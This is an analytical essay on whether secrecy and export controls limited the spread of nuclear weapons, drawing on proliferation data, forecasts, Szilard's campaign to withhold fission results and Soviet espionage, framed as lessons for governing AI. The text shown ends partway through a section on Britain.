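# Did secrecy and export controls limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and what does the record imply for controlling AI?

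## The nuclear record and the controls that might explain it

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. The United States built the first nuclear weapons in 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. No state has used one in war since. Eight other states have nuclear weapons today, which is a small number for a technology more than eighty years old, and there is no confirmed case of a terrorist group or other non-state organisation having one. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at Longview Philanthropy, points out in the magazine Asterisk that the jet engine, the microwave oven and the electronic computer date from the same decade, and that virtually every other invention of that era has spread throughout the world.

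The supply-side explanation is that few states have the bomb because governments made it hard to obtain, by keeping the knowledge secret and restricting the sale of materials and equipment. The demand-side explanation is that few states wanted it enough to make the sacrifices required. Robichaud treats the nuclear case as a counterexample to the belief that powerful technologies always spread widely, and he draws lessons from it for artificial intelligence (AI). Whether those lessons should include secrecy and export controls depends on how much of the nuclear record these controls can explain.

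### The states that have, or had, the weapon

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), published yearly by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that the world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement.

| State | First nuclear test | Warheads, January 2026 | Position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
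|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 5,042 | Recognised nuclear-weapon state |
| Russia (Soviet Union until 1991) | 1949 | 5,420 | Recognised nuclear-weapon state |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | Recognised nuclear-weapon state |
| France | 1960 | 370 | Recognised nuclear-weapon state |
| China | 1964 | 620 | Recognised nuclear-weapon state |
| Israel | None confirmed; first bomb in 1967 | 90 | Never joined |
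| India | 1974 | 190 | Never joined |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | Joined 1985, withdrew 2003 |

The year of a state's first test is easy to establish, but it can be far from the year the state acquired a weapon. India described its 1974 test as a peaceful explosion and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state only in 1998, according to *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009). Pakistan could probably assemble a bomb by the late 1980s, a decade before it tested one. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and the 1967 date comes from Robichaud. The warhead figures are estimates too. Kristensen and Korda estimate that North Korea may have produced enough material for at least 90 warheads but has probably assembled only about 60.

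The case that the controls worked is much weaker for the size of nuclear arsenals than for the number of states that have them. According to Robichaud, the United States and the Soviet Union had a combined 57,000 weapons at the end of the Cold War. The world total has fallen a long way since, as Russia and the United States dismantled old warheads, but SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) warns that the decline is likely to reverse in the coming years.

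Ten states have built nuclear weapons, one more than the table lists. The addition is South Africa, whose apartheid government secretly made six. According to the Turkish news agency Anadolu, the government meant them as a political deterrent that would draw international attention in a security crisis. South Africa began dismantling them in 1989 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and it is the only state to have given up an arsenal it built itself. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet weapons on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, although Moscow still controlled their launch. All three gave the weapons up in return for economic and security assistance. Counting them as nuclear-armed states would inflate the list, but they belong in the record because any explanation of why so few states have nuclear weapons must also cover why some gave them up.

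### Why the material is the hard part

A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, which means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Neither occurs in nature in a usable form. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way chemically. Enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, therefore has to exploit the difference in mass between the two isotopes, which is about one per cent. This is done a little at a time, today mostly in long rows of gas centrifuges. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and a state has to separate it chemically from the intensely radioactive used fuel, a step called reprocessing. Both routes take years and need large plants, special equipment and trained people. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme, spent most of its money on plants to make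 fissile material and only a small share on the laboratory that designed the bombs.

Robichaud calls highly enriched uranium and plutonium the limiting factor for nuclear weapons. Governments can watch, count and refuse to sell these materials. But a civilian power programme can have a legitimate use for the plants that produce them. Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), called this the "Achilles' heel" of the system, Anadolu reports, because the technical gap between civilian and weapons enrichment is relatively small. A state can therefore follow every rule and still acquire latency, which means it has not built a weapon but could do so fairly quickly. Robichaud estimates that about two dozen countries hold some latency as a hedge.

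### Controls on information, goods and intentions

The oldest of the controls restricts information. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material and using that material to generate power, except what the government decides it can safely release. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whereas other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The government interprets this rule as covering even information that a private person works out alone. The Act also cut off the exchange of weapons information with Britain, a partner in the wartime programme.

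This secrecy regime also loosened in places. In 1953 the United States launched Atoms for Peace, a programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology abroad, and Congress rewrote the Act the following year to allow it. For much of the 1950s and 1960s, the government opened up reactor science and exported it while keeping weapon design secret. Robichaud counts Atoms for Peace among the factors that sped up the spread of the physical ability to make a bomb.

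Controls on goods came later and in stages. By the early 1960s, Western allies were already withholding strategic goods from Communist countries under the Co-Com list, which President John F. Kennedy (1963) defended in *The President's News Conference*. Rules meant to stop any further state from getting the bomb grew out of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in 1970. Its members may export fissile material, and equipment specially made for producing it, only under IAEA safeguards. Inspectors check a state's records against what they can measure, so a government that diverts material risks discovery, although the safeguards do not physically prevent diversion.

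The treaty did not list the equipment in question. In 1971 a group of supplier states began meeting under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to draw up a list, which the Zangger Committee published in 1974. It became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers the requirement for safeguards. In May 1974 India exploded a device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters, including France, which was then outside the NPT, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at first called the London Club. Its guidelines date from 1978 and are voluntary. Each member writes them into its own law and licenses its own exporters. They cover technical know-how as well as hardware, so export controls also restrict some information. In 1992 the group added dual-use goods, which have ordinary industrial uses as well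 as nuclear ones.

The NPT is also the main formal instrument aimed at states' intentions. It recognises only the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. Those five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons and to pursue disarmament negotiations. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty now has 191 members, but Robichaud writes that in its early years it was "akin to a white picket fence" because France, China and several states with active weapons programmes stayed out. Inspections also depend on states' cooperation. Under a basic safeguards agreement, a state declares which sites and materials inspectors may see. The IAEA introduced the stricter Additional Protocol after it found undeclared activity in the 1990s, but the protocol binds only the states that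 accept it, about 140 when Robichaud wrote.

Other influences on states' intentions have no single starting date. One is the security guarantee, an ally's promise of protection, which can include nuclear retaliation on the protected state's behalf. In the years after India's test, the United States renewed such guarantees to allies in Europe and Asia that had no nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its own allies. Sanctions and the threat of force worsen the consequences for a state that pursues the bomb anyway. Regional treaties let neighbours reassure one another. The first to cover an inhabited region, the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, now includes all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean.

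Writers who credit "policy" with the short list of nuclear states often have these last measures in mind. *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, is a typical example. It judges the United States and its partners "relatively successful" and credits treaties, American security commitments and tough penalties, but not secrecy. An argument for AI secrecy based on the success of nuclear policy as a whole therefore relies on results credited to very different measures.

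### Few compared with what?

Calling the record a success also requires comparing it with something, and the obvious comparison is with the states that tried to get nuclear weapons. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) reports that 31 countries had at least explored setting up a weapons programme, 17 had launched one, and 10 had acquired deliverable weapons. Those ten are the nine nuclear-armed states and South Africa. Roughly 160 of today's UN members never explored a weapons programme.

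The middle figure is uncertain. When the James Martin Center, a research institute in California, reprinted the summary of Bleek's paper in June 2017, it gave sixteen programmes instead of seventeen. The count depends largely on what qualifies as a programme. In a rival dataset, the political scientists Jo and Gartzke code Australia as never having had one because it took part in a British project but ran none of its own, and Egypt because its ambitions never turned into a programme. They also warn that clear information on undeclared programmes is scarce because governments hide them. Such coding decisions carry over into other sources. Our World in Data (2024) bases its public series on the spread of nuclear weapons, which runs from 1938 to 2023, partly on Bleek's dates.

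By Bleek's figures, ten of the seventeen states that launched a nuclear weapons programme, or 59 per cent, acquired the weapon. This counts against the view that controls stopped determined states, because such controls should have caused many programmes to fail. Six of the ten had the bomb before the NPT opened for signature, and four of the remaining eleven states succeeded. But leaving out those six biases the result in the controls' favour, because it removes the early successes and keeps any early failures.

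More states dropped out earlier, between exploring nuclear weapons and launching a program to build them, but the figures cannot show whether export controls were the reason. A government may have decided that it did not want the bomb, or it may have been put off by the cost of building enrichment plants without a foreign supplier. The data record both simply as states that explored and stopped, although in the second case export controls would have worked, even if nobody was caught smuggling.

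The other common comparison is with what people expected. Asked about the stalled talks on a nuclear test ban at his news conference of 21 March 1963, Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling that by 1970, unless we are successful," there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He then imagined a president in the 1970s facing a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had the weapon. Yusuf reports this as 15 to 25 *new* nuclear states, but Kennedy's figures included the four that already had the bomb. The actual total in 1975 was seven, counting Israel and India.

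Yusuf surveyed six decades of forecasts by American intelligence agencies and independent experts and found that, like Kennedy's, they were on the whole far too pessimistic. Four of the best-known forecasts are examples.

| Forecast | States named | Of these, built the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960: able to make a few plutonium weapons within five years | 12 | 3 (France, China, India) |
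| Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, 1963: possible new nuclear powers within a decade | 8 | 4 (China, Israel, India, South Africa) |
| Leonard Beaton, British analyst, 1966: possible new nuclear powers between 1975 and 1985 | 8 | 2 (South Africa, Pakistan) |
| Central Intelligence Agency, 1975: potential and incentive to build nuclear explosives | 10 | 2 (South Africa, Pakistan) |

A good part of the gap between forecast and outcome may reflect the forecasters' mistakes rather than the effect of controls. Many early forecasters asked which states could build a bomb, not which wanted one. The National Planning Association, an American research body, worked from indices of technical and industrial capability, and so named Belgium, Canada and Switzerland in its first tier. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea appear in none of the three tiers that Yusuf lists. McNamara's memorandum did rate motives,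 and the ratings were more accurate than the list. Among the states without the bomb, he rated China's desire for it as high and Israel's as moderate to high, and those were the two that built one within his ten-year forecast period. However, he rated Egypt's desire as high as Israel's, and Egypt never built one. Yusuf concludes that the early pessimism came partly from treating technology, rather than intent, as the driving factor.

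Forecasts erred in both directions. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, American intelligence circulated a report that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Analysts also expected China's first device to use plutonium, but it used highly enriched uranium. An official estimate of 1966 correctly named India as the only country in a position to develop nuclear weapons over the next several years. Using Kennedy's number as the baseline means choosing one of the gloomier forecasts from a mixed record.

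Kennedy was also arguing for a test ban, and his figures described a world in which that effort failed. That August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground, so the effort at least partly succeeded and the forecast was never properly tested. Some of the warnings may have helped to bring about the measures that made them wrong, which would count in favour of those measures. Agreement among forecasters doesn't add much weight either, because forecasts that start from the same assumptions cannot confirm one another. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts and policy makers shared a "proliferation paradigm", a common view of the nuclear past and future.

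When Kennedy and McNamara predicted in 1963 that the bomb would spread, the Act of 1946 and its Restricted Data rules had already been law for seventeen years. Their forecasts cannot show what would have happened without the Act, so they are not evidence that secrecy in particular limited the spread. They might serve as a rough baseline for later measures such as the NPT and the supplier groups.

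Whether the controls limited the spread of nuclear weapons therefore depends on how many states would have built them without the controls. Ten states did so in a world with secrecy laws, safeguards, export controls, alliances and a treaty. If the number would otherwise have been eleven or twelve, the controls made little difference; if it would have been thirty, they were among the most successful policies of the last century. The answer also depends on which controls one imagines removing. To test the claim about secrecy and export controls, the relevant comparison is a world without those two but with the alliances and the treaty pledge intact.

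## The case for crediting secrecy and export controls

The strongest case for secrecy and export controls is that they delay nuclear weapons programmes. This is compatible with ten of the seventeen states that launched programmes getting the bomb. A state that cannot buy a reprocessing plant, or read how someone else built one, has to spend more years and more money working out how to build its own. During those years its government may fall, the enemy it feared may become less threatening, or diplomats may find something it wants more than the bomb.

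Even people who doubt the controls tend to concede that they cause some delay. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Alex Wellerstein, who wrote a history of American nuclear secrecy, said the most charitable argument for secrecy is that it may not stop a state, but if missing information adds any time or expense, diplomacy has longer to work. He does not think this is "a crazy argument", but says that evidence for it is hard to establish. Ellis (2001) makes a similar concession about controls on sales in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, arguing that traditional nonproliferation tools have little effect on newer suppliers of weapons technology, such as North Korea, but that in some cases they may slow a weapons programme or make it more expensive or politically damaging.

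### How delay could reduce the number of nuclear states

Controls that only delay a nuclear programme can still prevent a bomb, because a longer programme gives the government more time to cancel it. As a simple model, suppose a programme needs *t* years to produce a bomb and faces a constant annual rate *r* of being cancelled for political reasons. The probability that it finishes is then exp(−*rt*). At a rate of 5% a year, a ten-year programme has about a 61% chance of finishing. If controls stretch it to fifteen years, the chance falls to about 47%.

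| Cancellation rate per year | Chance of surviving 10 years | Chance of surviving 15 years | Fall in the number of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 86% | 5% |
| 5% | 61% | 47% | 22% |
| 10% | 37% | 22% | 39% |

The last column depends only on the rate and the length of the delay. At a 5% rate, a five-year delay reduces the number of successes by 22%, whether the programmes would otherwise have taken five years or twenty.

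These rates are illustrative, and the historical count is not enough to determine the real one. Ten successes in seventeen programmes would fit a 5% rate if programmes took about ten and a half years, or a 10% rate if they took a little over five.

The model also overstates the effect of the controls by assuming that all governments are equally likely to give up. If half the programmes instead belong to governments that will never cancel, and half to governments that cancel at a rate of 10% a year, the average rate at the start is still 5%. But a five-year delay then lowers the share of programmes that succeed only from 68% to 61%. Most programmes in the second group would have ended within ten years anyway, so the delay mainly affects governments that will never cancel, and it only postpones their bomb.

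Delaying a nuclear weapons programme prevents a government from getting the bomb only if the government eventually cancels the programme. The delay argument therefore depends on alliances, sanctions, treaty pledges and domestic politics to bring about those cancellations. This makes it more plausible than the claim that controls worked alone, but harder to test.

### Publication is permanent

A second argument is that wrongly withholding a fact is easier to correct than wrongly releasing it, because officials can publish it later but cannot take it back once it is published. Lewis Strauss, a former head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, held, in Wellerstein's paraphrase, that a secret once released is released for ever. Similarly, a government that refuses an export licence can approve the sale later, but it has little hope of recovering equipment once it is abroad.

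Wellerstein accepts the case for withholding any single technical fact. Releasing it might modestly help some work in solid-state physics, but in the worst case it might eventually help a hostile state or a terrorist group get a bomb, so waiting a few years seems to do little harm. In the 1950s even the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which campaigned against nuclear secrecy, chose not to publish material on the hydrogen bomb, which left it free to publish later.

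However, secrecy that does little harm when applied to one fact can do a lot when applied to thousands. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that this reasoning leaves governments with a swollen collection of secrets, most of them probably unimportant and some already on Wikipedia. He thinks the resulting ignorance and silence discouraged public debate and had long-term effects on the size of the American stockpile. If he is right, secrecy may have helped nuclear-armed states' arsenals grow even as it helped limit the number of such states.

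### Slower routes are easier to detect

Denying a state fissile material may also make its weapons programme easier to detect. A state that cannot buy the material has to produce it in plants that are large or give off detectable emissions, whereas it can assemble the weapon in a small laboratory. Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that for much of the period since the Cold War, a state had little chance of building a bomb undetected because fissile material was hard to acquire and the plants that make it were visible.

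The risk of detection affects what governments attempt. Allison and Herzog use the political scientist Vipin Narang's distinction between hedging, hiding and sprinting. A hedging state acquires latency through a legal civilian programme and puts off the decision about weapons. A hiding state works in secret and hopes to reveal a finished arsenal. A sprinting state races openly. Better detection makes hiding riskier and gives a cautious government more reason to stop at latency.

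Detection would also strengthen the delay argument, because foreign governments that discover a programme can use threats or incentives to press its sponsors to stop. In the model, if denial stretches a programme from ten years to fifteen and exposure raises the annual cancellation rate from 5% to 10%, the chance of success falls from 61% to 22%. Delay alone would lower it to 47%.

The historical evidence for this detection argument is mixed. Iraq built an extensive secret programme, partly by buying abroad, and safeguards inspectors largely missed it until 1991. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that civilian nuclear energy programmes increase a state's technical capacity but also make a parallel weapons programme more likely to be detected. A supplier that refuses to sell a power reactor may therefore lose a chance to see what the buyer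 is doing. The detection argument supports refusing to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants much more strongly than it supports refusing nuclear trade in general. Allison and Herzog also warn that the advantage may not last, because 3D printing and AI tools could shrink the facilities and expert workforce that a programme needs.

### The slowdown after suppliers coordinated

The timing of the spread also seems to favour export controls. Seven states had the bomb by the end of 1974, the year the Zangger Committee published its trigger list. Only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built one since. The rate fell from roughly one new nuclear-armed state every four years before the list to one every seventeen years after it.

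States seeking the bomb had more success in getting foreign help early in the Cold War than during the détente of the 1970s or after the Cold War ended, according to a review of Gheorghe (2019) from ISSF, an academic forum on international security. Gheorghe's article, *Proliferation and the logic of the nuclear market*, attributes this pattern to competition among suppliers. The more suppliers there are without a cartel to regulate them, the more fiercely they compete for customers. When they form a cartel, fewer countries can get what they need for a weapons programme. Gheorghe treats this competition as a key factor in how fast and how far the bomb spread, and believes it explains why there are nine nuclear-armed states instead of twenty-five or more.

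But too much else changed in the same decade for the dates to settle the matter. The NPT was new, and the United States was renewing its security guarantees to allies. Some of the states with the strongest motives had already built weapons, so the remaining candidates may have been less determined. Gheorghe expects suppliers to find cooperation harder when great-power competition intensifies. But when competition eases, other states may also have less reason to want a bomb, which makes it hard to separate the effect of supplier cooperation from that of weaker demand. Better evidence would have to come from individual programmes that lost a supplier.

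### Szilard's campaign to withhold fission results

The best early case for secrecy predates any law on the subject. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933. If a neutron striking a nucleus could release more than one new neutron, those could strike further nuclei, and the process could grow explosively. He patented the idea in 1934 and had the British government keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

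In January 1939 Szilard, then in New York, learned that uranium fission had been discovered, which gave him a mechanism that might work. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart used the physicists' letters and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that he might later send a cable asking for restraint. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

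The number of neutrons released per fission was still unpublished. By mid-March the Columbia physicists had estimated it at about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. On 15 March German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later, Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded a reluctant Fermi to ask the journal *Physical Review* to hold back the Columbia papers. On 31 March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still submit papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

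The plan came close to working. Two leading British physicists promised support, a rival American group agreed to hold back its papers, and Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, went along, though he doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts. Joliot refused because he believed in open science, worried about losing priority and funding, and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted by two refugees. He had also read a news report that wrongly suggested an American group had already published the French result. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility.

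Soon after the French paper appeared, George Thomson warned the British government and began experiments. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off government-backed research in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

If Joliot had agreed, secrecy might therefore have delayed the German programme, but it might also have delayed the Allied bomb. Wellerstein told Katja Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) that the real impetus for the Manhattan Project came in 1941 from British scientists who had concluded that the United States could build a bomb. Britain had started fission research early partly because of the paper that Szilard wanted Joliot to withhold.

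Szilard had more success in 1940. He held back his own paper on how to build a reactor, and in May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. In June, two Berkeley physicists who had not seen the connection with fission published the first step of the process Turner had described. Protests over their paper helped Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist, win over journal editors. Within weeks his committee was reviewing American papers on fission before publication and withholding the sensitive ones, with no government involvement.

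### Did the graphite secret mislead Germany?

The strongest claim for the campaign concerns a single measurement of how readily a reactor material absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they are more likely to split uranium nuclei. A good moderator must also absorb very few neutrons. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was scarce. Physicists express a material's tendency to absorb neutrons as a cross-section, given here in millibarns, and a lower figure is better.

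In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's absorption cross-section at 3.0 millibarns, which made graphite promising. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested withholding the value, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him to keep it secret. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite from the German firm Siemens and got 9.2 millibarns, of which they attributed about 7.5 to the carbon itself. A colleague had calculated that a chain reaction would be impossible above 7.8. Bothe concluded that carbon would not work, and the German project concentrated on heavy water but never got enough of it. Weart argues that if the American figure had appeared in print, "the course of World War II might conceivably have been changed".

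Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They translated the German reports and reran Bothe's experiment in a computer simulation. Pure carbon comes out at about 3.15 millibarns, so Bothe was wrong about carbon. But the Siemens graphite comes out at about 7.7 millibarns, so he was right that it was impractical as a moderator. The Siemens graphite contained impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, a strong neutron absorber. The least pure American graphite in their comparison had about half as much, and the graphite made for the first American reactor had 1.4 parts per million.

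Seeing the value in print might have led Bothe to look for an impurity. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months without seeing it. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew that the sample was impure and still rejected graphite, because it considered purer carbon practically impossible to make. Heating did not remove the boron. In January 1940, Siemens had lost its imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, and German steelmakers were desperately short of coke of any kind. The Americans overcame the same problem largely because they found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania.

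A defender of secrecy could reply that publication in mid-1940 would have reached Germany half a year before Bothe's test, in time to start looking for better graphite. A Siemens manager claimed in 1947 that the firm could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940. Park and colleagues suspect he meant graphite purified by heat, which would have kept its boron. The first American reactor also needed about 250 tons of graphite, far more than the small amount he described. Withholding the number may have discouraged a line of research, but German industry probably would not have turned that research into a wartime reactor. The secrecy may also have held back America's British allies, because they too regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

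The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *New report* (2015), summarises Grace's case study of Szilard as finding that his efforts "probably slowed the German nuclear project in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events could have gone. MIRI adds that the delay may have made little difference, because the German programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes Grace as finding limited or ambiguous success at best.

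The German scientists' own reactions do not settle the matter either. British intelligence recorded ten of them in captivity at Farm Hall, an English country house, as they heard about Hiroshima. The chemist Otto Hahn said that if the Americans had the bomb, they had been very clever in keeping it secret. But *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), a post on Wellerstein's blog, points out that Hahn was not really working on the military side of the programme, so his ignorance is little evidence of what others knew. According to The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, Wellerstein also argues that the Germans thought a bomb infeasible during the war and so were not looking for an Allied one. If so, their ignorance of the Allied bomb is weak evidence that secrecy worked.

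Wellerstein told Grace that the campaign created the first serious system for reviewing physics papers on security grounds, which later became part of the Manhattan Project's secrecy. This system was the campaign's most lasting result, although its founders expected it to be temporary.

### What would have to be true

The delay argument holds only if the controls added years, not months, to weapons programmes. For that, states must have had no quick substitute for what suppliers refused to sell. R. Scott Kemp doubts this, and *Expert: Curbing Tech Transfers Isn't Stopping Nuclear Proliferation* (Nextgov, 2014) reports his view that policymakers rely too heavily on restricting access to sensitive technology. Secrecy could cause a long delay only if a state could not soon discover the withheld facts for itself or steal them, as Soviet spies did during the Second World War.

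To have limited the spread of nuclear weapons, secrecy and export controls must also have delayed governments that might change their minds. If they mostly slowed governments that were certain to continue, they postponed those countries' first weapons without reducing the number of nuclear-armed states. The best evidence that they limited the spread would be a state that abandoned its programme for political reasons and would already have had a bomb by then if it had been able to buy the equipment or read the design.

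## The case that secret information was seldom the barrier

Alex Wellerstein told D'Agostino that, among states that built or tried to build nuclear weapons, success or failure did not usually depend on information that could be written down, such as a weapon design. He attributes the failures to politics, cost, treaties, allies, enemies and saboteurs. He thinks secrets are probably worth much less than the American secrecy system assumes, though he does not call them worthless.

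Wellerstein is less certain about secrecy as a policy. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), a review of his book *Restricted Data*, quotes his remark that if all the secrecy ended tomorrow "the world would not measurably become more dangerous". Yet the book reaches no verdict on whether nuclear secrecy works, as Sam Lebovic and Kaeten Mistry point out in *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a collection of reviews. "I still don't know," Wellerstein writes in the same collection, "and I am not sure I ever will." He can consistently believe that most secrets matter little without knowing whether thousands of them together delayed some government by a year.

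His argument does not count against export controls. According to Shapin, he ranks sensitive information below treaties, diplomacy and export controls on components that are hard to make, among other factors. Someone who accepts his view should think secrecy matters less, but may think controls on goods matter more.

Cases in which information leaked or a government withheld it offer a test. If missing information was the barrier, a large leak should have sharply sped up a programme, and a state that lost access should have stalled.

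### What the spies gave the Soviet Union

The largest leak went to Moscow. Soviet intelligence learned of Western bomb research as early as September 1941, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi's 1995 newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bombs, gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of a bomb. The Americans tested that design in New Mexico in July, in the Trinity test, and dropped a bomb of the same design on Nagasaki in August. Fuchs was not the only spy at Los Alamos. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, later admitted to Congress that his security staff were better at stopping leaks to the press, allies and legislators than at catching spies.

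Soviet designers then set out to copy the American bomb. They included some of the best physicists in Europe, and Stalin gave their work top priority. The copy still took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original.

Wellerstein told D'Agostino that the Soviets used Fuchs's data as a check on their own results, as a goal to reach and, to some extent, as a way to coordinate their research, rather than as a blueprint. Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues cite the historian Michael Gordin's finding that even in the few cases where Soviet engineers had full American details, they had to establish the properties of their own materials, because Soviet washers, solder and epoxies differed from American ones.

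The larger obstacle was the supply of fissile material. The Soviet Union had little uranium available in 1945 and relied at first on stocks seized in Germany and mines in eastern Europe. It then had to build an industry to turn the uranium into plutonium. Fuchs could help less with this because, according to Shapin, he seems to have known little about plutonium production.

Stolen designs might save so little time because a programme can design the weapon while it makes the material. Suppose that making the material takes *M* years, designing the weapon takes *D* years, and final assembly takes another *A* years. If the first two jobs run side by side, the first bomb takes max(*M*, *D*) + *A* years. When the material takes four years and the design three, a spy who cuts the design work to one year saves no time. Secrecy that adds one year to the design work does not delay the bomb, and secrecy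 that adds three years delays it by only two. This model leaves out information that shortens *M*, such as news of which production methods had worked, which could save time even when a weapon design could not.

Historians estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union little time. Lebovic and Mistry, citing Wellerstein's book, report that it did not speed up the Soviet bomb by much, "if at all". Others, including the historian David Holloway, put the saving at one or two years. In the model of cancelled programmes in the previous section, a delay of one or two years at a 5% annual cancellation rate would reduce the number of successes by about 5% to 10%. But Stalin was very unlikely to cancel, so perfect secrecy would probably have delayed the Soviet bomb without preventing it.

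According to Shapin, many scientists outside the intelligence agencies had expected other countries to have the bomb soon, perhaps within five years of 1945. The Soviet test in August 1949 was only about a year ahead of that estimate. It was nearly four years ahead of the American intelligence forecast of mid-1953. Crediting the spies with that whole gap would make their effect much larger, but it assumes that the forecast was a reliable guide to what the Soviet Union could have done alone.

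In September 1945 President Harry Truman told his secretary of state that there was no "precious secret" to steal. That November Winston Churchill told Parliament that the practical production methods needed protecting, and that nobody could transfer these by "sending over formulas". But the spy cases convinced many politicians that written secrets mattered most. After the arrest of Fuchs in 1950 and the trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, officials tightened the rules on documents and information rather than on production methods.

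### The report the American government published

Some of the information that the Soviets wanted was on sale in bookshops. Groves had asked the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth to write a history of the Manhattan Project, and the government released it days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Bernstein's *Secrets*, another review of Wellerstein's book, says Groves wanted an account of how the project had spent so much money. Lebovic and Mistry write that officials also hoped a generous account would keep the public from demanding more information.

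In his report, Smyth described how the Manhattan Project was organised, the basic physics of chain reactions and the main techniques for making fissile material, but gave only bare facts about how the weapon worked. Officials justified publication by arguing that everything in the report was already common knowledge among specialists, would soon come out anyway or was inessential to building a bomb. More than 103,000 copies had sold by the end of 1946. A Russian translation appeared in the same year, and Soviet scientists read it avidly. Even the project's own physicists learned from the report what colleagues in other specialities had been doing.

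No rush of new nuclear states followed the publication of the Smyth Report. The Soviet Union tested in 1949 and Britain in 1952, but both had been receiving information from inside the Manhattan Project well before the report came out. France was the next to test, in 1960. Bernstein thinks the report's real revelation was how hard the materials were to produce, and a government that read it carefully might have found it discouraging.

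But the Smyth Report is a weak test of whether the secrets officials kept mattered, because they held back the engineering, which they thought more sensitive than the physics. At most, its publication shows that other countries were not stopped by lacking a large body of information that had been top secret in July 1945. Lebovic and Mistry add that Smyth's emphasis on physics encouraged the public to believe in a single atomic secret hidden in the science.

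### Britain after the Americans cut it off

Britain is the clearest case of a state that lost access. It had wound down its own bomb project during the war and sent its nuclear scientists to join the American one. Wellerstein thinks Britain was already among the "other nations" from which Groves wanted to keep as much knowledge as possible. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then cut off the exchange of information.

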